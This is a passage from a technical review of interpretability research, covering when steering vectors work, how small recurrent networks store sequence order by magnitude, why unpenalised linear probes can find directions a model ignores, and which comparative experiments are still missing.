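*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found similar differences between still simpler concepts. Steering towards a continent raised the target word's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, while steering for whether a number is odd or even typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. Across the Pythia transformers, the number of steerable concepts rose with model size, but only from 5 of 23 to 9 of 23.

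Combining several concepts adds another difficulty, since their directions may overlap. For directions that steer a model's tone, *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between concise and expert, and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. If all the vectors have length one, adding both the concise and expert vectors moves the activation only 0.55 along each, while adding both the casual and empathetic vectors moves it 1.46 along each, compared with 1 for perpendicular vectors.

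By contrast, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that vectors for output language, jailbreaking and conciseness combine reliably when each is applied at the right layer and strength, and that nearly perpendicular vectors combine best. The two results are compatible if the tone directions overlap more than these do. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that some overlap is unavoidable once a model has more independent concepts than numbers in its activations.

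Nearly all of this evidence comes from transformers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves replication across architectures to future work. So steering vectors may carry over to recurrent models for broad traits but fail for concepts that are already hard to steer in transformers.

### Networks that store order by magnitude

Direction-based methods need each concept to have a direction, which isn't the case in some small recurrent networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network, to read and repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The networks' states had between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and networks of every size reached at least 95% accuracy.

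They expected the network to keep each position's token in its own linear subspace, a separate set of directions. To test this, they searched for such subspaces, replaced the value in one position's subspace with the value from another sequence, and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with only that token changed. They ran the same test on subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the success rates.

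| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Same direction, different magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The smallest networks instead use the same direction for a token wherever it appears and mark its position by magnitude. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), the first token has a magnitude of 1 and the second has a magnitude of 0.1. The four possible sequences give these states:

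- AA: (1.1, 0)
- AB: (1, 0.1)
- BA: (0.1, 1)
- BB: (0, 1.1)

A linear probe can read the first token by checking which number is larger, but it can't read the second. All four states lie on one line, and the second token alternates along it (A, B, A, B), so no single cut separates the As from the Bs. The network avoids this by repeating the first token, subtracting it from the state, and reading what is left.

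Adding a vector can still change the second token. Adding (0.1, −0.1) turns AB into AA and BB into BA, and this vector is also the contrastive direction between sequences that end in A and those that end in B. The edit in the table's last row is similar. Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position, then added the scaled difference between the new token's vector and the old one's. So in these networks an additive edit can work where a linear probe fails.

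Larger networks have enough room for separate directions. Thirty symbols in ten positions would need 300 directions, while the magnitude scheme needs only 30. The magnitude edit also works in the larger networks, perhaps because they too close their input gates progressively through the sequence, so its success there doesn't show that they lack linear subspaces. (The paper's introduction counts the 128-number network among the linear ones, but its single-token subspaces almost never worked.)

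Later work supports the main result in a network trained on real words, but changes the account of position. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) studied a 128-unit LSTM, another older recurrent network. It had learned to repeat the 30,000 most common English words, one speech sound at a time. Each sound's contribution was smaller at later positions, as the magnitude account predicts, but its direction also changed, so that the same sound had nearly perpendicular directions in distant positions.

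Momeni and colleagues edited single sounds to turn real words into invented ones. Scaling alone, with the 2024 formula, worked 63% of the time. Scaling plus a rotation that grew with position worked 72% of the time, even though it had fewer parameters. Separate subspaces for each position never worked, and subspaces covering two neighbouring positions worked 17% of the time. But these results come from one trained network, and they haven't shown that networks of other sizes or other recurrent designs learn the same scheme.

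Neither study included Mamba or a transformer. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models could face similar pressure, since they represent very many features in a comparatively small residual stream. They also note that the magnitude scheme suits recall in a fixed order and can't provide general access to stored information. In Mamba, a linear readout of the recurrent state might find which words the state contains but miss their order. The lens results from Mamba's 80-word lists can't rule this out because they count words regardless of position.

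### Probes that read without controlling

A probe can succeed by using a direction that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens with ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression without the penalty on large weights. If a researcher splits the activations into uncorrelated directions (their principal components), the weight on each direction $v$ is

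$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(v, f)}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $f$ is the quantity to predict, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance along $v$, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, the fit divides by the variance alone, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny chance correlation.

Suppose the model uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1, and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on them are 0.25 and 10, so the probe points about 89 degrees away from the direction the model uses. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights are 0.24 and 0.01, and the angle shrinks to about 2 degrees.

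Emneby and colleagues tested this in a small transformer that has to track the probable state of a hidden process, and in Llama 2 7B on the task of predicting people's birth years. To find a direction the model uses, they trained one directly on the results of interventions. In Llama, for example, they replaced one person's value along the direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. They then measured how far each probe's direction was from this causal one. For the small transformer, they compared planes because the target is two-dimensional.

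| Probe | Small transformer | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 89.8° | 84.7° |
| Ridge penalty chosen by intervention | 28.9° | 26.3° |

The unpenalised probes predicted the target best on the data used to fit them, but intervening along their directions hardly changed the models' outputs. In Llama, the intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, compared with 7.1 for the ridge probe and 6.4 for the causal direction. Testing on new examples revealed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe still predicted better than the ridge probe.

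The study covers regression probes for continuous quantities in two transformers, while most probes sort examples into classes. Choosing the penalty for its ridge probes also required interventions, so adding an arbitrary penalty isn't a complete solution.

The simplest probe that Paulo and colleagues used in Mamba, the difference between two means, is less prone to this problem because it matches the probe that a very large penalty would produce. But they didn't steer along the probe directions, so the probes' accuracy is only weak evidence that Mamba and a transformer use the information in the same way.

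### The missing experiments

None of these studies tested both kinds of method on the same pair of models with the same measure of success. Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B would be a good pair because they are similar in size and were trained on the same text. Researchers could take one task with several steps, such as indirect object identification, and one broad contrast, such as sentiment. For each, they would build a direction and search for a circuit in both models, then try to transfer them between the models. They would use a fitted map for the directions and match the parts of the two circuits by function.

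Each comparison also needs a control. A direction should be compared with a random vector of the same size, and a circuit with a random set of equally many components from the same layers. Several experiments in the table lack a control, and controls can change the conclusion, as Syed's did for misalignment directions.

An easier experiment would be to steer the narrow concepts from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* in Mamba and RWKV, where researchers have already run the logit lens for other tasks. If steering works for continents in those models but not for odd or even numbers, its limits carry over along with its successes.

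Models without a residual stream are the largest gap in the sample. The GRU and LSTM above have none, but each is a small network that learned one task. Researchers could fill the gap by testing an LSTM language model with several layers and no connections that skip a layer, trained on the same text as Pythia.
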